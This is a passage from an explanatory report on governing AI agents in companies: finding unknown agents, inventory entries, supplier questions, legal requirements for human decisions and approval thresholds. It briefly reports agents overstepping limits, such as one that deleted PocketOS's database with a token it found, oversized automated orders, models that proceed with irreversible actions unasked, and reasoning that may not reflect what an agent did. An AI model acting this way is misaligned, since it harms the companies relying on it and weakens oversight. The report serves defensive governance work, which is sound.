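The request comes from the planner's low-code workflow. The workflow doesn't show up in expense records because the company already pays for the tool. The tool's settings page lists the workflow under her name, and she describes it when asked how she requests prices.

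During quotation, a scan of computers finds a browser extension that one buyer uses to draft and send replies to suppliers. The buyer also suspects that two suppliers have agents answering their email, but only the suppliers can confirm this.

The purchasing agent then creates the order through a buyer's login. If nobody knew about the agent, the best clue would be orders placed under the buyer's name in the middle of the night.

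A haulier uses its login to the company's delivery portal to move delivery slots. The portal's records can't show whether a person or an agent is doing this, so the company has to ask the haulier.

At the invoice stage, the accounts payable software's settings show that the new assistant is on, although nobody remembers enabling it. The assistant clears invoice differences within the company's tolerance and emails suppliers about larger ones.

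The supplier record needs a separate search because it isn't part of any single purchase. The manufacturer lists every account that can change the record or propose a change. This takes an hour and produces a short list, which includes the purchasing agent and a portal where suppliers edit their own details. Last, finance checks whether its payment software can release a payment run automatically, and finds that it can but that the feature is turned off.

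The search has found a chain of agents. The planner's workflow requests prices, the purchasing agent places the order, and the accounts payable assistant can clear the invoice. The warehouse clerk may be the only employee who looks at the purchase between the low-stock report and the release of the payment run. Each agent's permissions seem modest, and if the three departments kept separate lists, each would see one tool that looks harmless. An inventory should therefore show which agents take part in the same process.

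### The inventory entry

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend a trusted registry that ties each agent to an approved role. They also recommend periodically comparing the registry with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. The denial rule works poorly for agents that use people's logins, because the system identifies them as employees with permission to enter.

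The manufacturer's entry for its purchasing agent might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the invented purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of purchasing, by name; the deputy covers absences |
| Purpose | Buy production supplies from approved suppliers at the lowest delivered price |
| Trigger | Any email to the purchasing mailbox, from any sender, at any hour |
| Identity | A buyer's login; the agent has no identity of its own yet |
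| Systems reached | Purchasing mailbox, supplier database, purchasing system, an outside delivery tracker |
| Actions allowed | Read and send email, create orders, match invoices, propose changes to supplier bank details; cannot release payments |
| Spending power | No limit set for the agent; about 400 orders a week |
| Supplier | The agent platform's vendor, and the company that provides its AI model |
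| Last review | April 2026, at launch; none since |

This entry is useful because the trigger and spending power together show that a stranger can start an agent that has no spending limit of its own. The company should fill in the actions and spending power based on what the agent's accounts allow, not on its instructions. Listing the trigger as "any sender" also gives a reviewer more information than "email" would.

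The owner should be a person who can switch the agent off and would notice if it behaved oddly. IMDA also allows a company to tie an agent's identity to a department or a supervising agent. A department is a weak choice because everyone in it can assume a colleague is watching. If the company names a supervising agent, that agent's own entry should lead to a person.

Some agents create other agents to handle parts of a task, and the six agencies warn that operators can't always see this happen. Each agent's entry should state whether it can create others and whether those get the same permissions. The agencies also want a registry of outside components, partly because attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble real ones. A column for each tool's exact name and source would help catch these.

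Draft guidance from NIST, the United States standards agency, goes further. It urges organisations to list models, agents, keys, datasets and embedded AI features with their permissions, according to the National Law Review. These fields help when a supplier changes a model or a key leaks, because the company can look up which agents are affected. The guidance is still unsettled, and NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) describes it as a preliminary draft from December 2025 that had received more than 1,400 comments. A mid-sized manufacturer could sensibly start with the nine fields above, filling them in first for agents that can spend money or change the supplier record.

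Inventories go out of date quickly. Drata recommends reviewing them every quarter and searching again after any new software or major update. On that schedule, the purchasing agent's review is overdue. Companies seem better at registering agents than at removing them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59 percent of respondents reported clear documentation of what their agents were for, but only 21 percent had a formal process for retiring them. An agent left over from a finished project may keep its access for years. If its last review is old and its owner has left, somebody should check whether anything still depends on it and then close its accounts.

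### What to ask suppliers

A supplier often knows about an agent feature months before its customers notice it. The cheapest time to ask is before signing, when the supplier still wants the contract. IMDA advises companies to require disclosure of what agents can do and how they handle data, and to check for narrowly limited keys, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls and access. For the invented manufacturer, that leads to questions such as these:

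- Which features can choose and carry out steps without a person starting each one?
- What triggers them, are they on by default, and can we switch them off?
- Which of our systems can they reach, through whose account, and can we narrow that access?
- Which model providers and other companies receive our data, and on what terms?
- Can we export a log of every tool call?
- Will you tell us before you add an agent feature or change the model behind one?
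- Who pays if the agent exceeds the authority we gave it?
- When we leave, how do we confirm that its access has ended?

At renewal, the questions should concentrate on what has changed:

- Which agent features have you added since we signed, and which are now on in our account?
- Have any existing features gained new permissions or triggers?
- Have you changed model providers, or have their terms changed?
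- What did the agents do in our account last year, and which permissions did they never use?
- Has any customer had an incident with these features?

Buyers can't answer these questions from the product's label. At the same London conference, Sarah Murphy, senior legal counsel at Colossyan, warned buyers about marketing claims, and the panel agreed that products sold as agentic may not be agentic. She also described products that use models from several providers, each with its own terms, which can add up to hundreds of terms that change with little notice. She advised buyers to choose a few non-negotiable points and concentrate the review on those. For the manufacturer, one might be that no feature may change bank details without a person involved.

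The company should ask a shorter set of questions of its bracket suppliers and hauliers, which don't sell software. It only needs to ask whether they use agents to answer email or use the portal, and whom to call when an agent makes a mistake.

Some suppliers will answer vaguely, and in that case IMDA suggests looking for another product, building one in-house or restricting what the agent may handle. Its framework includes the approach of MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, which by default confines agent features in bought software to that software's own ecosystem. MSD does this because suppliers test agents within their own products, but may not have exhaustively tested actions that cross into other products. Under that rule, the accounts payable assistant could match invoices but not write to the purchasing system. The purchasing agent, which needs both the mailbox and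 the purchasing system, would need an exception if it came from an outside supplier. The rule also limits the damage from a feature nobody noticed.

### Estimating how many remain unseen

A company will want to know how many agents its searches have missed. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check how many fish in a second catch are marked. If most of them are, the first catch included most of the fish in the lake.

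Suppose a search of the manufacturer's access records finds 40 agents, and walking through its processes finds 30. Twelve are on both lists, so the company knows of 58. The access records include 12 of the 30 agents found by the walk-throughs, or 40 percent. If they also include 40 percent of all the company's agents, the company has 100 agents in total.

The Chapman estimator refines this calculation, which tends to go wrong with small numbers. It adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

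(41 × 31 / 13) − 1 ≈ 97

That leaves about 39 agents unseen. Even if all its assumptions hold, the estimate of the total is rough, because the usual formula for its sampling error gives a 95 percent range of about 65 to 129 agents.

The most doubtful assumption is that an agent on one list is no more likely than other agents to be on the second. An agent that IT built and announced probably has its own service account, and staff will readily mention it. The planner's workflow runs under her login, and she might not think of it as an agent. Both searches tend to find the announced agent and miss the planner's, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimate. If the lists had shared only eight agents, the formula would have given about 140.

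The estimate doesn't count agents that neither search could ever find. If the company had 50 agents that ran on suppliers' servers and that nobody interviewed knew about, the two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 97.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. Suppose three agents appear under different names on the two lists and nobody notices. Counting them as matches raises the overlap to 15 and lowers the estimate to about 78. The estimate is also meaningless if the two searches look in different places. A scan of laptops and a check of supplier settings might share almost no agents, which would produce a huge total however thorough the searches were. The company should match the lists carefully and use the same definition of an agent for both.

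Once that is done, the more likely problem is that both searches miss the same kinds of agents, so 97 is better treated as a low estimate than as a midpoint. A third search that relies on different evidence is a good test. If network traffic turns up 20 agents, the company has some reason for confidence if 18 are already in the inventory, but not if 15 are new. The result applies only to agents that send traffic over the company's network.

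### What surveys show about visibility

*Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) describes a January 2026 online survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Of the respondents, 68 percent reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, but 82 percent had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, including 41 percent who had done so more than once. Token Security, which sells software that discovers agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's analysts did the analysis.

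The Alliance announced in a headline that 82 percent of enterprises "have" unknown AI agents, but respondents had reported finding previously unknown agents. Companies that search harder will find more of them, so the 18 percent that reported no discoveries may include some of the companies that looked least.

The Alliance's fuller description refers to an "AI agent or workflow" that security or IT hadn't known about, which could also include ordinary automation or an agent that the finance department had known about for months. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026) gives Token Security's version, in which the agents were created "entirely without the knowledge" of security, IT or governance teams. That is a stronger claim than saying those teams found out late.

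If both percentages cover all respondents, at least half reported both high confidence and finding agents they hadn't known about. The Alliance sees a mismatch between perception and reality, which is probably right for some of them, but the two answers can be consistent. A security manager who found unknown agents and then tightened the rules might have good reason to be confident. The Alliance also distinguishes between knowing enough to run agents day to day and being able to confirm that the list of agents is complete. A respondent thinking of day-to-day work could honestly report high visibility.

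Surveys with stricter questions get much lower figures. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* describes a Rubrik Zero Labs survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, in which 23 percent claimed full visibility into their agents. Rubrik's researchers thought even that figure was probably too high. In an Akto survey covered by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), 21 percent claimed complete visibility across agents' behaviour, permissions, tool use or data access. The surveys also had different respondents, so the wording of the questions may not explain the whole gap. Rubrik and Akto, like Token Security, are security vendors with an interest in the results.

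The Alliance describes no random selection of respondents, so people presumably chose whether to take part. OPRE's *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (2024), a United States government brief, explains that quotas can't remove the bias this creates. People who have just discovered a rogue agent may be more willing to answer questions about agents, or less willing if the discovery embarrassed them. It would be wrong to attach a margin of error to the 82 percent, although a random sample of 418 would have one of about four points. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research, which calls such margins misleading for self-selected samples and advises against claiming that such samples are representative.

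The survey doesn't show what share of companies have unknown agents, but roughly 340 respondents reported finding at least one, so the problem isn't confined to a few careless firms. Respondents most often found them in internal automation and scripting (51 percent), followed by platforms for language models (47 percent), then rented software with built-in automation and workflows made by developers (40 percent each). This casts doubt on Drata's rating of custom-built agents as easy to find because a company can ask its engineers. The ranking is uncertain, since security teams may look hardest at internal systems, but it is a good reason to check the scripts as well as ask the engineers.

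## When law and official guidance require a human decision

No general law requires a person to approve what an AI agent does. The binding rules mostly concern decisions about people, such as hiring, dismissal and credit. In a growing number of places, a company can't let software alone dismiss an employee, though it can let software order $4,000 of brackets without human review. Government guidance also covers actions such as making payments and deleting records, but it is voluntary for private companies.

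The binding rules start at different times.

| Binding rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Significant decisions about a person made solely by software | 25 May 2018 |
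| California privacy regulations | Significant decisions about people, including hiring | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | 1 July 2027 |
| US electronic-transactions laws | Contracts that software makes | 1999 onwards, by state; October 2000 federally |
| US Securities Exchange Act, section 13(b)(2) | Accounting controls at companies with US-registered securities | 1977 |

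### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and AI is high-risk if, for example, it is a safety component of a lift that an outside body must assess before sale. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit scoring, law enforcement, migration and the courts.

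Classification under Annex III depends on a system's purpose, so agents are classified the same way as other AI systems. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, contrasts a chatbot that answers general staff questions with a system that ranks job applicants. It also recommends that companies keep an approved note explaining why each system is or isn't high-risk.

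The hypothetical purchasing agent falls outside both annexes, because it buys parts from other businesses and Annex III doesn't cover ordinary procurement. But it would fall under the employment category if managers used it to score the buyers' performance, because that category includes monitoring and evaluating workers. It could also fall under credit scoring if it rated the creditworthiness of a supplier who trades as an individual.

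Suppose the manufacturer also has a recruitment agent that reads applications, scores them and rejects the lowest. Annex III lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so this agent is high-risk. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do a narrow procedural task, and an agent that only scheduled interviews could probably qualify. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and predicting from someone's data how well they would do a job is profiling.

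If the manufacturer builds this agent on a general-purpose platform not sold for recruitment, the Act can treat the manufacturer as the system's provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or puts their name on it. The manufacturer would then have to design the agent for human oversight as well as oversee it.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 is mainly a design rule for providers. They must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

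- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 requires all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agent that rejected applicants by itself could therefore satisfy Article 14 in principle, if a recruiter could see the rejections and reverse them.

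Article 26 covers deployers, the companies that use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The wording is the same in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which copies the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, so this summer's amendments did not change it. IAPP observes that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether a recruiter, for example, can put a rejected applicant back on the list or has time to read the application.

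*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The point about context seems right. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether a recruiter has to review 20 or 300 applications in a morning.

### The deferral to 2027 and 2028

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed the Annex III duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for Annex I products to 2 August 2028. Its preamble lists late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as the reasons. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the Annex III duties were due to start.

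High-risk systems already in use on the new dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The manufacturer could therefore launch its recruitment agent in November 2027 and avoid the rules for a time. The exemption may not last long, because suppliers often replace the models behind their agents, and a new model could be a significant change.

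Article 4 already covers both invented agents. It requires companies that use any kind of AI to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it. The original version, which applied from February 2025, required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union softened that requirement in July because it considered the stricter duty unsuitable for some companies, particularly smaller ones.

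### Decisions made solely by software

The deferral doesn't affect data-protection law, which the recruitment agent could be breaking today. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

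Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities explained what counts as human involvement. The involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines aren't law, but the authorities that wrote them also enforce the regulation.

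Suppose 300 people apply for a job and the recruitment agent shows a recruiter its top 20. Software alone has rejected the other 280, however carefully she reads those 20. Giving her a list of the 280 names and an "approve" button would hardly help, because if she spent half an hour on the list, each applicant would get about six seconds.

Having a person make the final decision may not be enough either. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same could apply to a supplier that scores job applicants if employers nearly always follow its ranking.

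The purchasing agent rarely makes such decisions, because most of its suppliers are companies. It might make one if it dropped a one-person workshop that depended on the manufacturer for most of its income.

Since February 2026, UK law has defined a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. It permits more of these decisions than EU law does, but people must still be able to get information about the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, so a company should check the current text before relying on it.

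### California's rules on hiring and firing

California's privacy agency sets a fairly precise test of human involvement in automated decisions. Businesses subject to the state's main privacy law must comply with the agency's regulations on these decisions from 1 January 2027. A business is exempt only if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

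California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) allows them to rely primarily on one, as long as a person corroborates the output. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

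The reviewer can corroborate the output with the data behind it or with other evidence, such as personnel files, colleagues' reviews or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employee must receive a written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. The employee can also ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

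Allowing the reviewer to use the same data as the software is a weakness. Suppose software recommends dismissing one of the manufacturer's warehouse clerks because the delivery records show repeated miscounts under his login. A manager who opens those records will find the same miscounts. She would need to talk to the clerk to learn that two colleagues also use his login.

The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers will probably argue that the system was only one factor among several. But once an enforcement case shows that an automated system was used to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 per violation. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law and can also seek punitive damages. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an earlier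 version would also have let workers sue.

SB 947 doesn't cover hiring. In 2025, a bill covering hiring, promotions and job assignments reached Governor Newsom, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). He vetoed it as "overly broad", and *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he first wanted to see how well the privacy agency's regulations worked. The recruitment agent therefore has to meet those regulations in California, while SB 947 would apply to an agent that recommended dismissals.

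### Orders that bind the company without review

In the United States, a company must usually honour an order placed by its purchasing agent, even if nobody read it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has enacted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. An electronic agent is any program that can start or answer a transaction without a person's review, so the term also covers software much simpler than an AI agent.

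According to the statute's official comments, such a program is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw that AI might one day allow programs to act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition. Under a similar rule in the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract isn't invalid just because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided the law attributes the agent's action to the party the contract would bind.

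Disputes are therefore likely to be about whether an order counts as the manufacturer's own act. If a thief steals the agent's credentials and places an order, the manufacturer can argue that it doesn't. If a misleading email leads the agent to order from an innocent supplier, that argument is weaker, because the manufacturer's own tool placed the order. An internal $5,000 limit probably won't help the manufacturer against a supplier that didn't know about it.

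The uniform act's rule on errors protects individuals who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's machine. A shopper who types 100 instead of 10, and gets no chance to correct it, may be able to cancel. A company whose own agent makes that mistake has to rely on ordinary contract law, under which a court may release it from the contract if, for example, the supplier had reason to know of the mistake.

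The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed this more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. It provides that a contract remains valid even if no person reviewed it. It also attributes an automated system's actions to whoever uses the system to take them, unless the parties agreed on a different procedure for attributing them. But the other party can't rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

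Under that test, a supplier that usually ships 500 brackets a month would struggle to enforce an order for 500,000. The fastener orders that the purchasing agent made ten times too large are a harder case, because each was far bigger than usual but, at $4,500, would not have looked absurd. The manufacturer could avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing with its suppliers that orders above a certain value need confirmation from a named person.

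### Approvals and financial reporting

Companies with securities registered in the United States must keep internal accounting controls. These must give reasonable assurance that transactions, and access to the company's assets, follow management's "general or specific authorization". A manager who approves one order gives specific authorization. General authorization is a standing policy, such as letting the purchasing agent reorder listed parts from approved suppliers up to a set amount. The statute therefore allows the agent to place orders that nobody approves individually, if management has set the limits and the company has controls to keep the agent within them.

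The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires management to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion on those controls. Under AS 2201, the main US standard for these audits, auditors examine whether a control operates as designed and whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so. If a company's books depend on a manager reviewing orders, and he approves 400 a week without opening them, an auditor could find the control deficient even if every order was correct.

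AS 2201 also lets auditors reuse earlier test results for a fully automated control if the program hasn't changed, because such software isn't subject to human lapses of attention. This reasoning suits the ordinary software that blocks an order above a limit, but it hardly applies to the agent's choice of supplier, which can vary between runs.

These rules would apply to the invented manufacturer only if it had US-registered securities. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, the boards of many listed companies must either declare whether their material controls were effective or explain why they haven't done so. This applies to financial years starting from January 2026.

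### The official guidance compared

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies take the most restrictive position, advising that agents be used only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also give rules for approving high-impact actions, because an agent on a low-risk task can still take a dangerous action.

They recommend human approval for actions where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. For example, a person should review a request to delete logs before it is carried out. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

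IMDA is more concerned with workload. Its framework, in the version of May 2026, considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. It recommends requiring approval at significant checkpoints, and names four kinds:

- **High-stakes actions and decisions**, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in healthcare or legal matters, or doing anything that may create liability.
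- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- **Outlier or atypical behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **User-defined limits**, such as a user's own rule that purchases above a certain amount need approval.

The atypical behaviour category would have covered the oversized fastener orders, which passed a $5,000 limit. The irreversible actions category is very broad. Read literally, "sending communications" includes every email in which the purchasing agent asks for a price. Nobody could review all of those for long, so a company has to decide which communications matter enough to review.

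IMDA's framework also describes X0PA, which sells AI recruitment software. X0PA has humans make the decisions at shortlisting and final selection, and trains recruiters to recognise what its agents handle badly, such as unusual career paths. This fits Article 14 of the EU's AI Act well. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, it would also matter whether the recruiters look at applicants the agents ranked low.

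Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology, announced its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* on 4 June 2026. The addendum is best-practice guidance, but government agencies using AI agents are expected to apply it. It divides its criteria into those agencies "must" meet and those they "should" meet.

Agencies must make a human accountable for agents' decisions and keep a human either "in the loop" or "on the loop". With a human on the loop, the system runs autonomously while people observe it and intervene when needed. Agencies must also make it possible to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. But approvals for high-impact tools, and safeguards against agents bypassing them, are only "should" criteria. An agency could arguably meet every mandatory criterion by having a person who watches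 the agent and can stop it, without requiring approval for any action. That would fall short of what the six cyber agencies recommend for high-impact actions.

| | Six cyber agencies | IMDA | Digital Transformation Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Organisations deploying agents | Australian Government agencies |
| Suitable tasks | Low-risk and non-sensitive only | Depends on a risk assessment | Depends on the use case |
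| Prior human approval | Before high-impact actions | At significant checkpoints | "Should" for high-impact tools |
| When things go wrong | Stop and refer uncertain cases to a person | Deny the action if no approver is reachable or no policy covers it | Rollbacks, alerts and kill switches |

All three call for a named person or organisation to remain accountable, and single out actions that are hard to undo or have serious effects. They differ most on whether monitoring an agent can replace approving its actions, and on how far to trust an agent's explanation of what it did. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests recording a model's step-by-step reasoning to help explain its decisions, but IMDA warns that this reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

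None of the three sets an amount above which a person must approve an order. A company that wants more human control than the law requires has to choose that amount itself.

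## Setting the thresholds for human approval

An approval threshold is the rule that determines which of an agent's actions must wait for a human decision. The invented manufacturer already requires its buyers to get a manager's approval for purchases above $5,000, and it could apply the same limit to the purchasing agent. This would cover only part of what the agent does, because some actions, such as proposing a change to a supplier's bank details, have no price.

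### Rating actions instead of agents

Risk ratings, like levels of human involvement, work better for single actions than for a whole agent. If the whole purchasing agent were rated high-risk, a buyer would have to approve every request for a quotation, and if it were rated low-risk, the agent could change bank details without approval.

IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, a Singapore company that sells business automation, set approval thresholds for its own IT support agent. Dayos scored each type of support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60 percent of tickets, such as password resets, directly with the employee who asked, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix that an engineer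 must approve. It doesn't handle the last 10 percent, which includes security changes.

This is Dayos's own account, and it includes no error rates. It also seems optimistic in counting password resets as fully reversible. In Meta's account recovery breach, the system sent password resets to the wrong people, and a second reset doesn't undo what an intruder has already read. Dayos's agent has a lower risk because it serves employees rather than the public, but the risk remains.

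The details of an action can matter as much as its type. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to do that. Deleting it permanently is riskier, although the request is the same. Similarly, the purchasing agent uses the same tool to reorder 500 brackets at the contract price and to order 5,000 from a supplier it found this morning. A company therefore has to consider a tool call's contents and circumstances when classifying it.

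A company shouldn't leave it to the agent to decide when an action needs human approval. Pochampally tested ten models on 156 short invented scenarios, many in pairs meant to differ in only one respect. The models went ahead less often when an action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. The models also asked less often when they had to carry out a task than when they judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but a company that only asks an agent what it would do could get a falsely reassuring answer.

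Written rules worked much better. Three of the models chose correctly 97 to 100 percent of the time when a written policy settled the question, though these were fairly simple cases. People need the written policy too. The three computer science students who labelled Pochampally's 156 scenarios all agreed on only 79 of them.

### Five factors and four outcomes

Five characteristics of an action are worth checking:

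- **Size of loss.** This is the damage a mistake could do, which may be much more than the price on the order. A $40 part that arrives late can stop a production line.
- **Reversibility.** The company must be able to undo the action before the harm occurs. It can usually cancel an order only until the supplier accepts it.
- **Effect on outsiders.** Suppliers and customers may act on what the agent tells them, and the company can't correct their records.
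- **Data sensitivity.** Nobody can recall a confidential drawing once it has left the company.
- **Novelty.** A first order from a new supplier gives the agent less to compare with, so mistakes are more likely.

Depending on the answers, the agent proceeds, proceeds and notifies someone, waits for approval, or is forbidden to act. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* uses the first three outcomes, based on impact and reversibility. Dayos's untouched tickets are an example of the fourth. Where the law requires a human decision, as it can in hiring, that requirement overrides the factors.

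Companies often turn such factors into a score. It is safer to use the highest risk rating on any one factor than to average them, because an average can understate a serious risk. A change of bank details, for example, can send later payments to the wrong account, but its average would look mild because the change moves no money by itself, takes seconds to retype and involves one short number.

The manufacturer might classify its agent's actions as follows. The entries are invented, and the $4,000 figure comes from a calculation later in this section.

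| Action | Main reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read supplier emails, contracts and past prices | Changes nothing, provided the agent can't send the contents elsewhere | Proceed |
| Send an approved supplier a standard request for a quotation | Commits the company to nothing | Proceed |
| Order a listed part from an approved supplier, up to $4,000 | Small loss, and often time to cancel | Proceed and notify |
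| Place an order above $4,000 | Likely loss justifies the cost of a review | Wait for approval |
| Order from a new supplier, or at a price well above the last one | The agent has little to compare with | Wait for approval |
| Send an email that accepts terms or promises to buy | May form a contract without an order | Wait for approval |
| Match an invoice when the price also agrees with the signed contract | Contract gives a check independent of the agent's order | Proceed and notify |
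| Match any other invoice | The agent would be checking its own work | Wait for approval |
| Propose a change to supplier bank details | Every later payment depends on it | Wait for approval |
| Enter or confirm that change | Would remove the human check | Forbid |
| Send one supplier's prices to another | Nobody can recall them | Forbid |
| Change its own limits or the list of approved suppliers | Would weaken every other control | Forbid |

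The table lists email three times because an email's contents matter more than the act of sending it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* includes all external communications among the actions that need stricter approval. If an agent asks for prices all day, reviewers would have to go through hundreds of routine messages to find the few that commit the company to anything.

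"Proceed and notify" helps only if somebody reads the notice in time to act on it. A buyer who receives 350 separate notices a week will soon stop opening them. A daily list with the most unusual orders at the top would be more useful, as long as it arrives before most suppliers ship.

An action belongs under "forbid" when the agent has no good reason to take it or when an approver couldn't make it safe. The purchasing agent can do its whole job without editing the list of approved suppliers, so the company gains nothing by asking a person to review such edits.

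### Supplier bank details

The approval threshold for changes to bank details is the hardest to set, because the agent can process a request without error and still cause a loss. Suppose a fraudster sends a convincing email in a supplier's name, giving a new account number. The agent reads the email correctly, finds the right supplier and copies the number accurately. No test of the agent's accuracy would reveal a problem, and no one can tell from the email alone whether the request is genuine.

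The simplest policy is to forbid the agent from handling these requests and send them straight to a clerk. If the company gets only a few each week, this takes little of the clerk's time. A company might still let the agent propose changes because it already reads the mailbox, can spot requests that arrive in the middle of other correspondence, and can put them all in one queue.

A proposed change looks finished, so a clerk who sees the supplier's name, the new account number and an "approve" button may well approve it. The manufacturer should therefore let the agent only open a request with the original email attached. A clerk then makes the usual call to the phone number on file and types in the account number that the supplier reads out, instead of approving the one in the email. A colleague confirms the change.

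The company could also hold the first payment to any new account for a few days to give the real supplier a chance to object. If the company can't ensure that the clerk makes the call, it should forbid the proposals as well.

### Tencent's defaults for a coding agent

IMDA's framework also sets out the permissions that Tencent gives its coding agent, CodeBuddy, by default. They sort actions by type.

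| Action | CodeBuddy's default |
|---|---|
| Read files and folders | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval, which lasts for that session |
| Run a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer | Approval, which then lasts permanently for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the network | Approval |
| Use an outside tool | Rules that allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check the first time someone connects a new tool server |

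Users and organisations can adjust these defaults for each project. A prototype with no access to live systems might allow routine edits without approval, while a project that holds passwords or customer data would need more approvals. CodeBuddy also checks for suspicious commands and can require approval even if the user has already approved a similar command. In IMDA's example, a developer has approved a command that fetches a page of documentation. A later command fetches the same page but also writes an unexpected file to the machine, so the developer has to approve it separately.

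The design sensibly matches approval to the risk of each action, but it has two weak points. The first is that reading needs no approval, which is safe only where the agent can't find any credentials. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database got its access from a token it found on the user's machine. The second is permanent approval, because, as AWS points out, a person then makes the decision when granting the approval rather than when the agent acts. AWS recommends tying each grant to a specific command, resource or pattern of inputs, excluding riskier actions or requiring their approvals to be renewed periodically, and never approving a whole type of operation at once.

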